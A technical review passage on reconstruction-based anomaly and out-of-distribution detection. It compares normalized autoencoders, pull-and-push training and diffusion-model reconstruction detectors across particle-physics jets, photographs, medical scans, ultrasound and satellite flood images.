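The CMS researchers first used this distance to decide when to stop training. It rose sharply just as the AUROC began to fall, and computing it requires no semivisible jets. They then used it as the loss, which gives the Wasserstein normalized autoencoder. Training adjusts the weights so that samples moving towards lower error end up where the familiar jets are. This requires the error to be low there and higher elsewhere, although the loss does not directly minimize the error on the data.

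The new version trained without diverging and detected best when the Wasserstein distance was lowest. Across a grid of possible semivisible jets, it matched or beat every normalized autoencoder in the study, and retraining from different random weights changed the AUROC by less than 2 points. It did equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input. It could also detect top-quark jets when the researchers swapped the roles and trained it on semivisible jets.

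The researchers used the signal to tune the detector, so this success does not show that a user could have set it up without any idea of the signal. They fixed the number of sampling steps at ten, then chose the step size, noise and temperature that gave the highest AUROC for semivisible jets, provided that the samples matched the distribution of the familiar data and the Wasserstein distance was minimal. Much larger steps gave a higher AUROC, but the researchers rejected them because the samples no longer matched the data. These constraints limit the signal's influence on the settings but do not remove it. In a stricter test, researchers would choose the sampler only by how well its samples match the familiar data, and calculate the AUROC afterwards.

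They also started each batch of samples from the previous batch's final points, replacing 5 per cent with random ones. A similar method had failed for Yoon and colleagues on digits, but this one sampled the jets accurately. A sampler that works on eight features may not work on images, and the Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Its sampling error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n points with d features, so with eight features, halving the error could take 256 times as many jets.

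Even with eight features, computing the distance took about 90 per cent of the time for each training batch, and training could take up to ten times as long as it does for a normalized autoencoder. For larger inputs, the collaboration suggests an approximation that needs less computation, comparing the two groups along many individual directions.

### A range that is too wide or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues start from the shape of a network's learned range, their term for the set of inputs it can rebuild. If two familiar classes each lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets cross at right angles along a line, the ideal network rebuilds every point on the sheets and no others.

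If the range is too wide, the network also rebuilds mixtures of the classes. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness and use it to explain the 1s that the detector for 4s, 5s and 7s missed.

If the range is too narrow, the network may keep only the line that the sheets share, a tendency the paper calls meet preference. Suppose each class has a variance of 1 along this line and 1 along its own separate direction. Across both classes, the shared line still has a variance of 1, but each separate direction has only 0.5, because half the data do not vary along it. A linear autoencoder with a one-value code therefore keeps the shared line and poorly rebuilds familiar points that lie far from it.

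In a small test, the familiar points lay near two lines in a plane. A linear autoencoder with a two-value code rebuilt the whole plane and had an AUROC of 45.6. With a one-value code, it rebuilt familiar and unfamiliar points about equally badly and scored 42.2. A ReLU network with a two-value code, which rebuilt little besides the two lines, scored 100.

### Pull and push

To keep the range from growing too wide, Yamaç and colleagues train on deliberately altered copies of familiar inputs. For a familiar input x, its altered copy x̃ and the network's reconstruction x̂ of that copy, the added loss is

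$$L_{PP} = d(\hat{x},x) + \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde{x},x) - d(\hat{x},\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where d is the distance between two inputs. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean original. The second pushes it away from the altered copy until it is at least α times as far away as the original. The total loss also includes the ordinary error on unaltered inputs.

If x̃ is a distance of 2 from x and α is 1, a network that copies x̃ has a loss of 2 from the pull and 2 from the push, while a network that returns x has a loss of zero. Setting α to 0 removes the push and leaves a denoising autoencoder, where a network that copies x̃ has a loss of only 2.

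The paper compares these versions on four image datasets, treating one class at a time as familiar, and on Arrhythmia, a tabular dataset of heart recordings with several familiar classes. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 20 broad groups, each treated as a class. The version in the last column adds the second autoencoder inside the code space, trained with the same kind of loss. Scores are AUROC for the image datasets and F1 for Arrhythmia.

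| Dataset | Ordinary | Pull only | Pull and push | With second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR10 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 68.9 |
| Arrhythmia | 60.8 | 63.1 | 67.7 | 70.8 |

The pull accounts for most of the improvement on both MNIST datasets, while the push contributes more on the others. The gains on photographs are modest. On CIFAR-100, the final version is still about 10 points behind ARNet, which trains a network to restore information removed from images.

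The second autoencoder is more useful when there are several familiar classes. With seven MNIST digits as familiar, it raised the AUROC from 72.2 to 81.6. On the digits 4, 5 and 7, it raised the AUROC from 89.7 to 90.9. In that test, a second autoencoder trained only to minimize ordinary error had no effect, because it could copy the codes.

The gains were largest for detecting damaged photographs. Yamaç and colleagues trained on 8,693 clean images and tested on noise, blur, rain and underwater haze. Over 16 tests, the average AUROC was 50.4 for an ordinary autoencoder and 92.9 with pull and push. The ordinary autoencoder copied almost everything, so its error (converted from decibels) was only about 8 per cent higher on the most heavily blurred images than on clean ones. With pull and push, the error was about 20 times as high on those heavily blurred images as on clean ones.

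That network's error on clean images was also about 90 times the ordinary autoencoder's. A user who chose the network with the lower error on familiar images would therefore have picked the ordinary autoencoder, which detects almost nothing.

### How far the added training reaches

Both approaches constrain the reconstruction error only where training places a sample or an altered copy of an input. The normalized autoencoder uses a sampler to search for regions where its error is low, so the user does not have to guess what an anomaly looks like. But the error can stay low in any region the sampler never reaches. AUROC barely changed when samples started from training data, which shows that an inadequate sampler can remove nearly all the benefit of the method.

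Pull-and-push training avoids this search, but someone has to decide how to alter the inputs. Yamaç and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only around the alterations used in training. They pasted rotated patches into digits, scrambled patches and colour channels in photographs, and shuffled features in heart records. If real anomalies differ from familiar data in some other way, the training may not raise their reconstruction errors.

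In the photograph tests, detection also improved on some alterations that the guarantee doesn't cover. Training used blur, noise, resampling and compression, but no rain or underwater haze, yet the AUROC rose from 44.0 to 94.6 on rain and from 29.5 to 96.7 on underwater images. But it fell from 72.7 to 60.8 on the lightest motion blur, even though training included blur.

For the five datasets in the table, Yamaç and colleagues used validation data that included anomalies to choose α and the version of the network to keep. The exact value of α made little difference once it was large enough. On CIFAR10, the AUROC varied by less than 0.3 points between α = 2 and α = 6. Without anomalies, it is harder to decide when to stop training, as the CMS researchers found with their normalized autoencoder. Their Wasserstein version makes this easier, because held-out familiar data is enough to find the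 stopping point.

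## Reconstructing one image from a hundred noise levels

Normalized autoencoders and pull-and-push training both change how the network learns. Graham and colleagues instead train a diffusion model in the usual way and use the added noise as the bottleneck. They combine reconstructions from 100 noise levels into one score. They conclude that this removes the need to tune the bottleneck for each dataset.

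### How much of an image survives the noise

The noise schedule determines how fast noise replaces the image. At step i, the process multiplies every pixel by √(1 − βᵢ) and adds Gaussian noise with variance βᵢ. After t steps, the share of the original pixel values that remains is

$$a_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\sqrt{1-\beta_i}$$

In the paper's stated schedule, β rises linearly from 0.0015 to 0.0195 over 1,000 steps. The first step keeps 99.9 per cent of each pixel value and the last keeps 99.0 per cent, but the losses compound.

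Suppose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels is one unit brighter than its surroundings. After t steps the difference in brightness is a_t. The noise has a standard deviation of s_t in a single pixel and s_t/8 in the average over the 64 pixels.

| Noise level t | Surviving signal a_t | Noise in one pixel | Noise in the patch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
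| 500 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 700 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

At t = 100, even a single bright pixel stands out from the noise. At t = 500, the patch is still visible but a single pixel is not, and at t = 700 the patch has disappeared too.

The reconstructions follow the same pattern. With a model trained on house numbers (SVHN), reconstructions of familiar images still resembled the originals up to about t = 500 to 600. Reconstructions of photographs, faces and flipped house numbers began to differ from their inputs after t = 100 and barely resembled them by t = 400. Above about t = 700, the model mostly generated new house numbers, whatever the input. The most useful levels for this model should therefore lie between t = 100 and t = 600, where it can still fill in missing detail correctly for house numbers but not for other images.

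These limits depend on image size. The images in this test were 32 by 32 pixels, so the patch in the example covers a sixteenth of the picture. In a 128 by 128 image, a patch covering the same share has 1,024 pixels, so the noise in its average is only 0.03. At t = 700, the patch's signal of 0.06 would still be about twice the noise.

The schedule may also have differed from the one in the paper. The instructions for Graham and colleagues' released code use a "scaled linear" schedule, in which β starts and ends at the same two values but its square root rises linearly. This leaves more of the image at every level, with a_t at about 0.34 for t = 500 and 0.13 for t = 700.

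### From 200 distances to one score

The detector compares each reconstruction with the input using two distances, MSE and LPIPS. LPIPS passes both images through a trained vision network and compares the resulting features instead of the pixels. The network here is AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. LPIPS correlates well with human judgements of how similar two images look.

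For each new image, the detector works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at 100 levels, t = 10, 20, …, 1000.
2. Run the denoiser from each noisy version back to a clean image.
3. Measure the MSE and the LPIPS between each reconstruction and the original, which gives 200 numbers.
4. Turn each number into a Z-score, by subtracting the average for held-out familiar images at the same level and with the same distance, and dividing by their standard deviation.
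5. Average the 200 Z-scores.

As a formula, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{m}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\frac{d_m(x,\hat{x}_k)-\mu_{k,m}}{\sigma_{k,m}}$$

where x̂ₖ is the reconstruction from the k-th noise level, d_m is one of the two distances, and μ and σ come from the calibration set.

The Z-scores are necessary because errors grow with the noise. Suppose the MSE of familiar images averages 0.01 at a low noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and 0.20 at a high one, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new image with errors of 0.02 and 0.20 has a total error of 0.22, which is well within the normal variation around the familiar average of 0.21. But its Z-scores are 5 and 0, so their average of 2.5 reflects the unusual error at the low noise level.

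Averaging also treats only large errors as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Graham and colleagues tried two alternatives that learn which combinations of the 200 numbers are normal, a Gaussian mixture model and a one-class support vector machine. Both did worse than the average on nearly every pair. For a model trained on CIFAR10 photographs and tested on faces, they scored 55.8 and 56.8, while the average scored 68.5. The paper suggests that these methods overfit when the errors of familiar and unfamiliar images are noisy and overlap.

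### Results on photographs and medical images

Density-of-states estimation (DoSE) was the strongest of the earlier methods compared on the 15 pairs of datasets. It takes the log-probability that a Glow model assigns to an image, along with the two terms that make it up, and flags images for which these numbers are unusual. The diffusion detector had a higher AUROC than DoSE on 13 of the pairs. On CIFAR10 against house numbers, the diffusion detector scored 97.9, DoSE 96.4 and the plain autoencoder 3.2.

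Several of the 13 wins were by less than a point, and the clearest gains came from flipped images.

| Familiar images | Upside down: DoSE | Upside down: diffusion | Mirrored: DoSE | Mirrored: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 67.1 | 88.6 | 55.3 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR10 | 51.0 | 63.2 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| CelebA | 69.6 | 93.3 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| SVHN | 50.3 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 61.6 |

These results suggest that the diffusion model had learned something about how clothes and faces are arranged. Detection stayed near chance for mirrored faces and photographs, most of which look ordinary either way round. The 68.5 on CIFAR10 against faces is a weaker result, because faces are a different kind of image, and the plain autoencoder did better on that pair with 75.3.

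On the six kinds of medical image, the reconstruction method scored at least 99.3 at both image sizes. DoSE's score fell to 76.5 for the model trained on chest X-rays at 64 by 64 pixels, and to 79.5 for hand X-rays at 128 by 128. Graham and colleagues think larger images help because the model can reconstruct familiar ones from higher noise levels, so more of the 100 reconstructions are useful. The task was also fairly easy, since no model had to tell a healthy scan from a diseased one.

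### What a hundred reconstructions cost

An ordinary sampler runs the network once for every step, so a reconstruction from t = 500 takes 500 evaluations. Reconstructing one image from each of t = 10, 20, …, 1000 would take 10 + 20 + … + 1000 = 50,500 evaluations. Graham and colleagues instead use PLMS, a fast sampler that can take longer steps because it combines the network's latest noise prediction with earlier ones. They use 100 steps for the whole range, so the reconstruction from the lowest level takes one evaluation and the one from the highest takes 100. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 evaluations, about as much computation as generating five images with the ordinary sampler.

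The user can also skip levels. With 25 starting levels, the number of evaluations fell to 1,225 and the AUROC fell by an average of 0.58 points. With 13 levels, the method needed 637 evaluations and the AUROC fell by an average of 1.49 points. With only four levels, the score on clothes against digits fell from 97.4 to 82.2.

When computation is limited, leaving out the high noise levels, which need the longest chains, works better on average. Seven levels spread over the whole range took 343 evaluations and had an average AUROC of 76.4 across the fifteen pairs. Twelve levels up to t = 600 took 342 evaluations and averaged 77.8.

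The steps of one chain have to run in order, but the chains for different levels can run at the same time. With enough hardware, reconstructing an image at every level would take no longer than running the longest chain. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, but less so for self-driving cars.

### Hiding half of the image instead

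While Graham and colleagues were developing their detector, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), described in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*. LMD masks part of an image, uses a diffusion model trained on familiar images to fill in the gap, and compares the result with the original. A model trained on faces should closely reproduce the missing part of a face, but should reproduce the missing part of a fire hydrant less accurately.

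The mask is a checkerboard of 8 by 8 squares that hides every other square. On a 32-by-32 image, each square is 4 by 4 pixels. An ordinary diffusion model can fill in the hidden squares without further training:

1. Start from an image of pure noise at the highest noise level.
2. Denoise the whole image by one step.
3. Take the original image, add noise to bring it to the same level, and copy its visible squares into the image from step 2.
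4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

At every step, the denoiser has to produce hidden squares that fit the visible ones. LMD then measures the LPIPS distance between the filled-in image and the original. It repeats the filling-in and measurement ten times, swapping the visible and hidden squares each time, and uses the median distance as the score. This reduces the effect of chance, since the model sometimes fills in a familiar image badly or an unfamiliar one well.

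Liu and colleagues tested LMD on 12 pairs of small-image datasets. Its average AUROC was 90.7, the highest of the eight methods compared. When trained on CIFAR10 and tested on house numbers, LMD scored 99.2, while their plain autoencoder scored 2.5, close to the 3.2 that Graham and colleagues measured. With the datasets swapped, LMD scored only 91.4, below the autoencoder's 98.1.

The mask is also a bottleneck, and the best mask depended on the data. For CIFAR10 against house numbers, all six masks that Liu and colleagues tried scored between 97.8 and 99.2. For MNIST digits against KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the 8-by-8 checkerboard scored 98.4 and a finer 16-by-16 one scored 99.7. A single square covering the centre of the image scored 47.9, because it hid too much of the digit for the model to restore. For large face images against other photographs, the central square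 worked slightly better than the 8-by-8 checkerboard, because faces are regular enough for the model to fill in a large gap plausibly. The 8-by-8 checkerboard was a good compromise across these tests.

LMD is also slow. Each of its ten attempts runs the full chain of 1,000 steps, for a total of 10,000 evaluations per image. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) measured 191 seconds per image for LMD on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 3.6 seconds for the detector of Graham and colleagues, which used 350 evaluations. The detector of Graham and colleagues also had a higher average AUROC in those tests (81.7 against 77.1).

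### The choice of image distance

Besides using 100 noise levels, Graham and colleagues changed how they measured reconstruction error. Their autoencoders used MSE (one version added the distance between codes), while their diffusion detector combined MSE with LPIPS. They also report results for the diffusion detector with MSE alone, with LPIPS alone, and with MSE at a single noise level, t = 250. The table gives the AUROC for five pairs of datasets, with the familiar dataset first, and the average over all fifteen pairs.

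| Noise levels and distance | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | CIFAR10 / SVHN | CIFAR10 / CelebA | CelebA / SVHN | SVHN / CelebA | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level, MSE | 91.8 | 37.8 | 60.2 | 67.3 | 94.2 | 66.8 |
| 100 levels, MSE | 92.4 | 40.2 | 70.3 | 77.5 | 99.7 | 71.7 |
| 100 levels, LPIPS | 95.4 | 98.5 | 50.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 74.8 |
| 100 levels, both | 97.4 | 97.9 | 68.5 | 100 | 99.6 | 79.5 |

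With MSE, going from one noise level to 100 raised the average by about 5 points, and adding LPIPS raised it by about 8 more. On CIFAR10 against house numbers, the extra levels barely helped, and only LPIPS brought the score above 50.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the mask with noise at a single level, t = 500, and kept LPIPS and the median of ten attempts. This version scored 97.6 on CIFAR10 against house numbers, almost the same as the detector with 100 levels. A single level can therefore be enough for this pair if the distance is right. The problem of choosing the level remains, because they had picked t = 500 for its generally good results.

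MSE probably fails because of the complexity bias again. If the bias affects most or all noise levels, averaging over them cannot remove it. In Liu and colleagues' examples, a model trained on other images fills in house numbers with noisy artefacts. These may add little to the MSE, but they change the edges and textures that AlexNet detects. LPIPS also scales the feature vector at each position to the same length before comparing, so a faint artefact on a smooth background can count as much as a strong one on a busy background.

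MSE sometimes works better than LPIPS. On CIFAR10 against faces, MSE scored 70.3 and LPIPS only 50.5, and LPIPS was also worse for the model trained on house numbers. Liu and colleagues compared four distances for LMD, and none was best in every case. Two of the four were SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and a SimCLRv2 distance, which is the angle between the two images' features in a network that learned its image features without labels.

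| Distance used in LMD | CIFAR10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR10 / SVHN | KMNIST / MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 54.8 | 15.5 | 83.5 |
| SSIM | 62.4 | 32.9 | 92.2 |
| LPIPS | 60.7 | 99.2 | 97.8 |
| SimCLRv2 | 71.3 | 97.0 | 92.0 |

Combining the two distances, as Graham and colleagues do, is sensible when the user cannot tell which one will work. The combination beat both MSE and LPIPS on nine of the fifteen pairs and came within 1.8 points of the better one on the other six. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the idea by adding SSIM, statistics of texture and frequency, and a measure of how stable the network's internal features are. They warn that a learned distance such as LPIPS can miss anomalies that differ in texture or slight changes of shape if its network ignores those differences. They recommend choosing distances according to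 the kinds of change that matter most in the application, but a user who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can only partly follow this advice.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage over autoencoders comes from the diffusion model, because Graham and colleagues did not test the autoencoders with LPIPS. With MSE alone, the diffusion detector scored 40.2 on CIFAR10 against house numbers, much better than the autoencoder's 3.2 but still worse than guessing. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that LPIPS generally detected unfamiliar images better than MSE with a variational autoencoder, even one trained to minimize MSE. An autoencoder scored with LPIPS might close part of the gap.

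### The range of noise levels

The choice of range still matters even when the reconstructions cover all the noise levels. Graham and colleagues lowered the highest starting level from 1000 to 200 in stages, keeping the levels 10 apart.

| Highest level t | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | CIFAR10 / SVHN | CIFAR10 / CelebA | SVHN / upside-down SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 68.5 | 58.2 |
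| 800 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| 600 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 56.3 | 62.0 |
| 400 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 50.5 | 63.6 |
| 200 | 69.7 | 90.8 | 45.6 | 62.7 |

The full range had the best average over the fifteen pairs, 79.5 compared with 74.7 for levels up to 200. The paper concludes that the method is robust to levels that carry no useful information, and so does not need tuning. The average supports this conclusion, but the levels above 400 made detection about 5 points worse for upside-down house numbers and 18 points better for faces.

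The improvement on faces is surprising, because very little of the image survives at those levels. Under the stated schedule, a_t is about 0.03 at t = 800, yet leaving out the levels above 800 lowered the score by 6 points. A likely explanation is that the error remains informative even when the reconstruction has nothing to do with the input. Suppose the model ignores the input x and returns a random familiar image y. The average squared distance between them is

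$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2 = \|x-\bar{y}\|^2 + V$$

where ȳ is the average familiar image and V is the variance of the familiar images around it, summed over the pixels. V is the same for every input, so the MSE at these levels measures how far x lies from the average familiar image. If faces tend to lie further from the average CIFAR10 image than CIFAR10 photographs do, the highest noise levels will help to detect them. This would also fit the better result of MSE on this pair.

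At those levels the detector measures the input's distance from the average image, not whether the model can reconstruct it. Computing this distance doesn't require a diffusion model, and like other simple measures, it can miss unfamiliar images because they can easily lie close to the average. A smooth grey image, for instance, may be closer to the average photograph than most real photographs are.

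### Choices that noise removes and choices that remain

A user of this detector no longer has to choose a latent dimension or a single noise level. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* that reconstruction detectors still need a new model whenever the in-distribution data change.

The method also requires choosing which distances to use, which noise levels to include and how to combine the results. Averaging the Z-scores gives every level the same weight, but the levels are not spread evenly over the amount of surviving signal. With the stated schedule, 30 of the 100 levels lie above t = 700, where the surviving signal is 6 per cent or less. A schedule that added noise more slowly would put more levels in the range where reconstructions still depend on the input.

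Graham and colleagues used the same settings for all the photographs and medical images, so a user can use them as defaults. This is an advantage over the autoencoders, for which no tested bottleneck worked on every pair. But showing that these defaults worked well required tests on unfamiliar images, and the same settings can fail on a new kind of data.

The group encountered such a failure when it extended the method to three-dimensional scans. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, trained on 614 head CT scans. These scans are too large for an ordinary diffusion model, so a separate compression network first shrinks each one. The diffusion model reconstructs the compressed scan from 50 noise levels, and the compression network expands each reconstruction to full size for comparison with the original. The researchers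 tried reducing the number of positions in the scan by a factor of 64, 512 or 4,096.

| Unfamiliar scans | 64 times smaller | 512 times smaller | 4,096 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus MRI | 3.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Head CT with all values cut to 1 per cent | 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Head MRI | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Head CT with slices missing at the top | 46.1 | 94.6 | 99.8 |
| Head CT with left and right swapped | 53.5 | 61.2 | 58.6 |

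With the weakest compression, the detector almost always rated two kinds of unfamiliar scan as more familiar than scans like its training data. Graham and colleagues attribute this reversal to the noise schedule, which they had kept the same for all three input sizes. Weaker compression leaves a larger input, and the same noise hides less of it. The model could therefore reconstruct these scans, which consist largely of values close to zero, with small errors from many of the 50 noise levels. The group proposes adjusting the schedule to input size in future work.

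The paper requires the compression network to reconstruct its inputs well, which a user can check with familiar scans. Weaker compression generally preserves more detail, so this check would not rule out the setting that failed.

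## Ultrasound and satellite images: choosing one noise level

Graham and colleagues average over many noise levels, but most applied detectors reconstruct each input from a single level. This takes less computation but brings back the problem of choosing the bottleneck. The studies in this section use brain scans, fetal ultrasound, satellite images, factory photographs and robot actions. In several of them, the best level depended on the anomaly.

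### Why AnoDDPM changed the noise

AnoDDPM (Wyatt, Leach et al., 2022) is used to look for lesions in brain scans by reconstructing each scan from t = 250. The noise has to hide the lesion but leave enough of the scan for the denoiser to reconstruct that patient's brain anatomy.

Gaussian noise hides large lesions poorly because it mostly averages out over their area. Suppose a lesion of 20 by 20 pixels is 0.3 brighter than the tissue around it. Under the schedule that Graham and colleagues describe, this difference shrinks to 0.63 of its original size at t = 250, or 0.19. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.78 in one pixel but only 0.04 in the average over the lesion's 400 pixels. The lesion therefore stands out by almost five standard deviations, and the denoiser can restore it. The averaged noise would not match the remaining brightness difference until about t = 550, and by then the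 brain's finer structure would be lost too.

AnoDDPM instead uses simplex noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. If the pattern's light and dark patches are as large as the lesion, they do not cancel when averaged over it. The noise over the lesion then stays close to 0.78, about four times the surviving signal, so a fairly low noise level can hide a large lesion.

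### One level on different datasets

In their comparison on whole images, Graham and colleagues kept AnoDDPM's single level of t = 250 but replaced its noise with Gaussian noise. On the six kinds of medical image, this version scored between 87.7 and 99.4, while the detector with 100 levels always scored at least 99.3.

On small photographs, the best noise level depended on the pair of datasets. Raising t from 250 to 500 lowered the AUROC from 90.4 to 74.8 for a model trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR10. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose from 37.8 to 51.0, which is still no better than guessing. The two scores add up to 128.2 at t = 250 and 125.8 at t = 500, so by the measure that Finke and colleagues use for complexity bias, doubling t mainly shifted performance from one direction to the other, and the detector had learned about the same amount at both levels.

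### Fetal ultrasound and the noise paradox

*Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Mykula, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) compared six noise levels on scans from around the middle of pregnancy. One network selected images showing the brain in a standard plane, another removed the background, and an expert checked the results. This left 252 images from 95 patients for developing the detector. The separate test set had 18 images from eight patients with anomalies and 12 images from five healthy patients.

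They tested AnoDDPM with both kinds of noise, as well as AutoDDPM, a later method that makes a coarse reconstruction and then refines it. They scored each scan by multiplying the absolute pixel error by LPIPS. The table gives the AUROC for all three versions, and the mean absolute error on healthy scans for Gaussian noise.

| Noise level t | Healthy error, Gaussian | AUROC, Gaussian | AUROC, simplex | AUROC, AutoDDPM |
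|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.013 | 43.5 | 70.8 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| 150 | 0.015 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 65.7 |
| 250 | 0.016 | 63.8 | 45.8 | 55.5 |
| 300 | 0.018 | 57.4 | 49.0 | 66.6 |

With Gaussian noise, t = 50 gave the most accurate reconstructions of healthy scans and the worst detection. The model reconstructed abnormal scans just as accurately, with the same average error of 0.013. Detection was best at t = 250, and the AUROC was lower at t = 300.

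Mykula and colleagues connect this result with the "noise paradox", which they credit to the 2023 paper by Bercea, Neumayr and colleagues that introduced AutoDDPM. Noise weak enough to preserve healthy tissue also preserves the anomaly. Stronger noise removes the anomaly but changes healthy tissue, so the anomaly map marks healthy areas as abnormal. This is the bottleneck dilemma within a single image. A user who had only healthy scans and chose t by reconstruction error would pick t = 50.

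For simplex noise, by contrast, the lowest error on healthy scans (0.034) and the highest AUROC were both at t = 50, so choosing by healthy error would have found its best level. But using the same rule to choose between noise types would have ruled out simplex noise, because its healthy error was higher than that of Gaussian noise at every level. Mykula and colleagues are wary of simplex noise because it left visible artefacts in healthy and abnormal scans, and they suspect that it interacts with the grainy noise already in ultrasound images.

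The test set is too small to rank these settings. With 18 abnormal and 12 healthy images, an AUROC near 64 has a standard error of about 10 points, and several images come from the same patient, which adds to the uncertainty. The 43.5 at t = 50 could be due to chance, and so could the difference between 63.8 and 57.4. The paper's headline result, an area under the precision-recall curve of 79.8 for AutoDDPM at t = 300, should be compared with the roughly 60 that a random ranking would score, since 60 per cent of the test images are abnormal.

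### Satellite images before and after a flood

In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) argue for low noise levels. A diffusion model determines an image's overall layout at high noise levels and its details at low ones. Satellite images of a flooded town and a dry town have similar layouts, so the difference should appear in the details.

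They trained models on images of Germany and Louisiana taken before floods, and tested whether the models could tell images taken after the flood from those taken before it, images with visible flooding from those without it, and images of one region from those of the other.

One detector adds noise, removes it in a single step and averages the error over several random draws. Another, called ODEED, avoids random noise. In this study the noise level t is the standard deviation of the noise, and the image is not scaled down. With D(x, t) for the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, ODEED moves the image along the path

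$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x - D(x,t)}{t}$$

from t = 0 up to a chosen level t₀, then follows the same equation back to t = 0. The difference between the starting image and the final one is the reconstruction error.

The argument for ODEED is that random noise makes the reconstruction of the same image vary between attempts. It is less clear what acts as ODEED's bottleneck. If the solver could follow the path exactly in both directions, every image would come back unchanged, familiar or not. Errors arise because the solver takes a limited number of steps, 20 in most cases and five for noise levels below 1. ODEED therefore seems to rely on these steps being less accurate for unfamiliar images, rather than on noise destroying information.

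The table gives AUROCs, with G for models trained on Germany and L for models trained on Louisiana.

| Detector and distance | After flood, G | After flood, L | Visible flooding, G | Visible flooding, L | Other region, G | Other region, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, MSE | 28.4 | 26.3 | 57.9 | 68.5 | 84.9 | 28.3 |
| One step, MSE | 28.8 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 73.4 | 86.3 | 33.5 |
| One step, LPIPS | 74.5 | 90.9 | 60.5 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
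| ODEED, MSE | 65.6 | 69.0 | 83.6 | 86.9 | 41.2 | 60.9 |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 87.9 | 94.5 | 75.3 | 64.1 | 54.3 | 68.3 |

ODEED was the best of these detectors on both flood tasks. It worked better with LPIPS as the distance when the whole image had changed in appearance, and with MSE when the flooding was local. At a threshold that passes 95 per cent of images without visible flooding, ODEED with MSE still missed 33 per cent of flooded images in Germany and 43 per cent in Louisiana. Nearly all the miss rates reported for this task are multiples of 1/15 for Germany and 1/35 for Louisiana, which suggests that the tests contained only about 15 and 35 flooded images.

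The autoencoder may have been a weak baseline. Le Bellier and Audebert gave it a code of 512 values because that size reconstructed validation data best, but this criterion tends to favour a loose bottleneck.

ODEED did poorly at recognising the other region. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that at low noise levels the model can rebuild landscapes it has never seen. Results from the German model support this explanation. It separated Louisiana images taken before and after the flood as well as the Louisiana model did (94.6 against 94.5, with LPIPS), but its errors were higher on both groups. A threshold set on German images would therefore not suit Louisiana, even though the German model still ranks the Louisiana images well.

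The best t₀ also depended on the task and the distance. With MSE, low levels were best for detecting visible flooding, and medium levels were best for distinguishing images taken before the flood from those taken after. With LPIPS, the order was reversed. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that a local change has little effect on LPIPS, so revealing it takes more noise. They treat t₀ as a parameter to tune on validation data, but finding the best level for detecting floods requires images of floods.

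Averaging over low noise levels did not solve this. Another of their scores averages the squared error over noise levels below a limit, weighted either as in training or linearly, and its AUROC for images taken after the flood was between 49.2 and 53.2. Unlike Graham and colleagues, they did not put the errors from each level on a common scale before averaging.

A preliminary test on clouds gives a reason to try a simpler method first. A diffusion model trained on cloudless images detected cloudy ones with an AUROC of 85.1, but the average brightness of the image scored 88.3. However, at a threshold that passes 95 per cent of cloudless images, the diffusion model missed 29 per cent of cloudy ones, while brightness missed 42 per cent.

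### Choosing a level for each image

If a large anomaly needs more noise than a small one, the detector could estimate the anomaly's size and then choose the level. Tebbe and Tayyub (2024), in *Dynamic Addition of Noise in a Diffusion Model for Anomaly Detection*, do this for photographs of manufactured products:

1. Extract features of the image with a pretrained vision network that has been adapted to the products.
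2. Find the 20 training images with the closest features, and average their distances from the image.
3. Place this average in one of ten equal bins, which cover the range of the same measure among the training images.
4. Multiply the highest allowed level, 80, by the bin number and divide by ten.

An image in bin 3 gets a noise level of 24, which the method rounds to 20, and an image in bin 10 gets 80. The method puts every image in bin 2 or higher.

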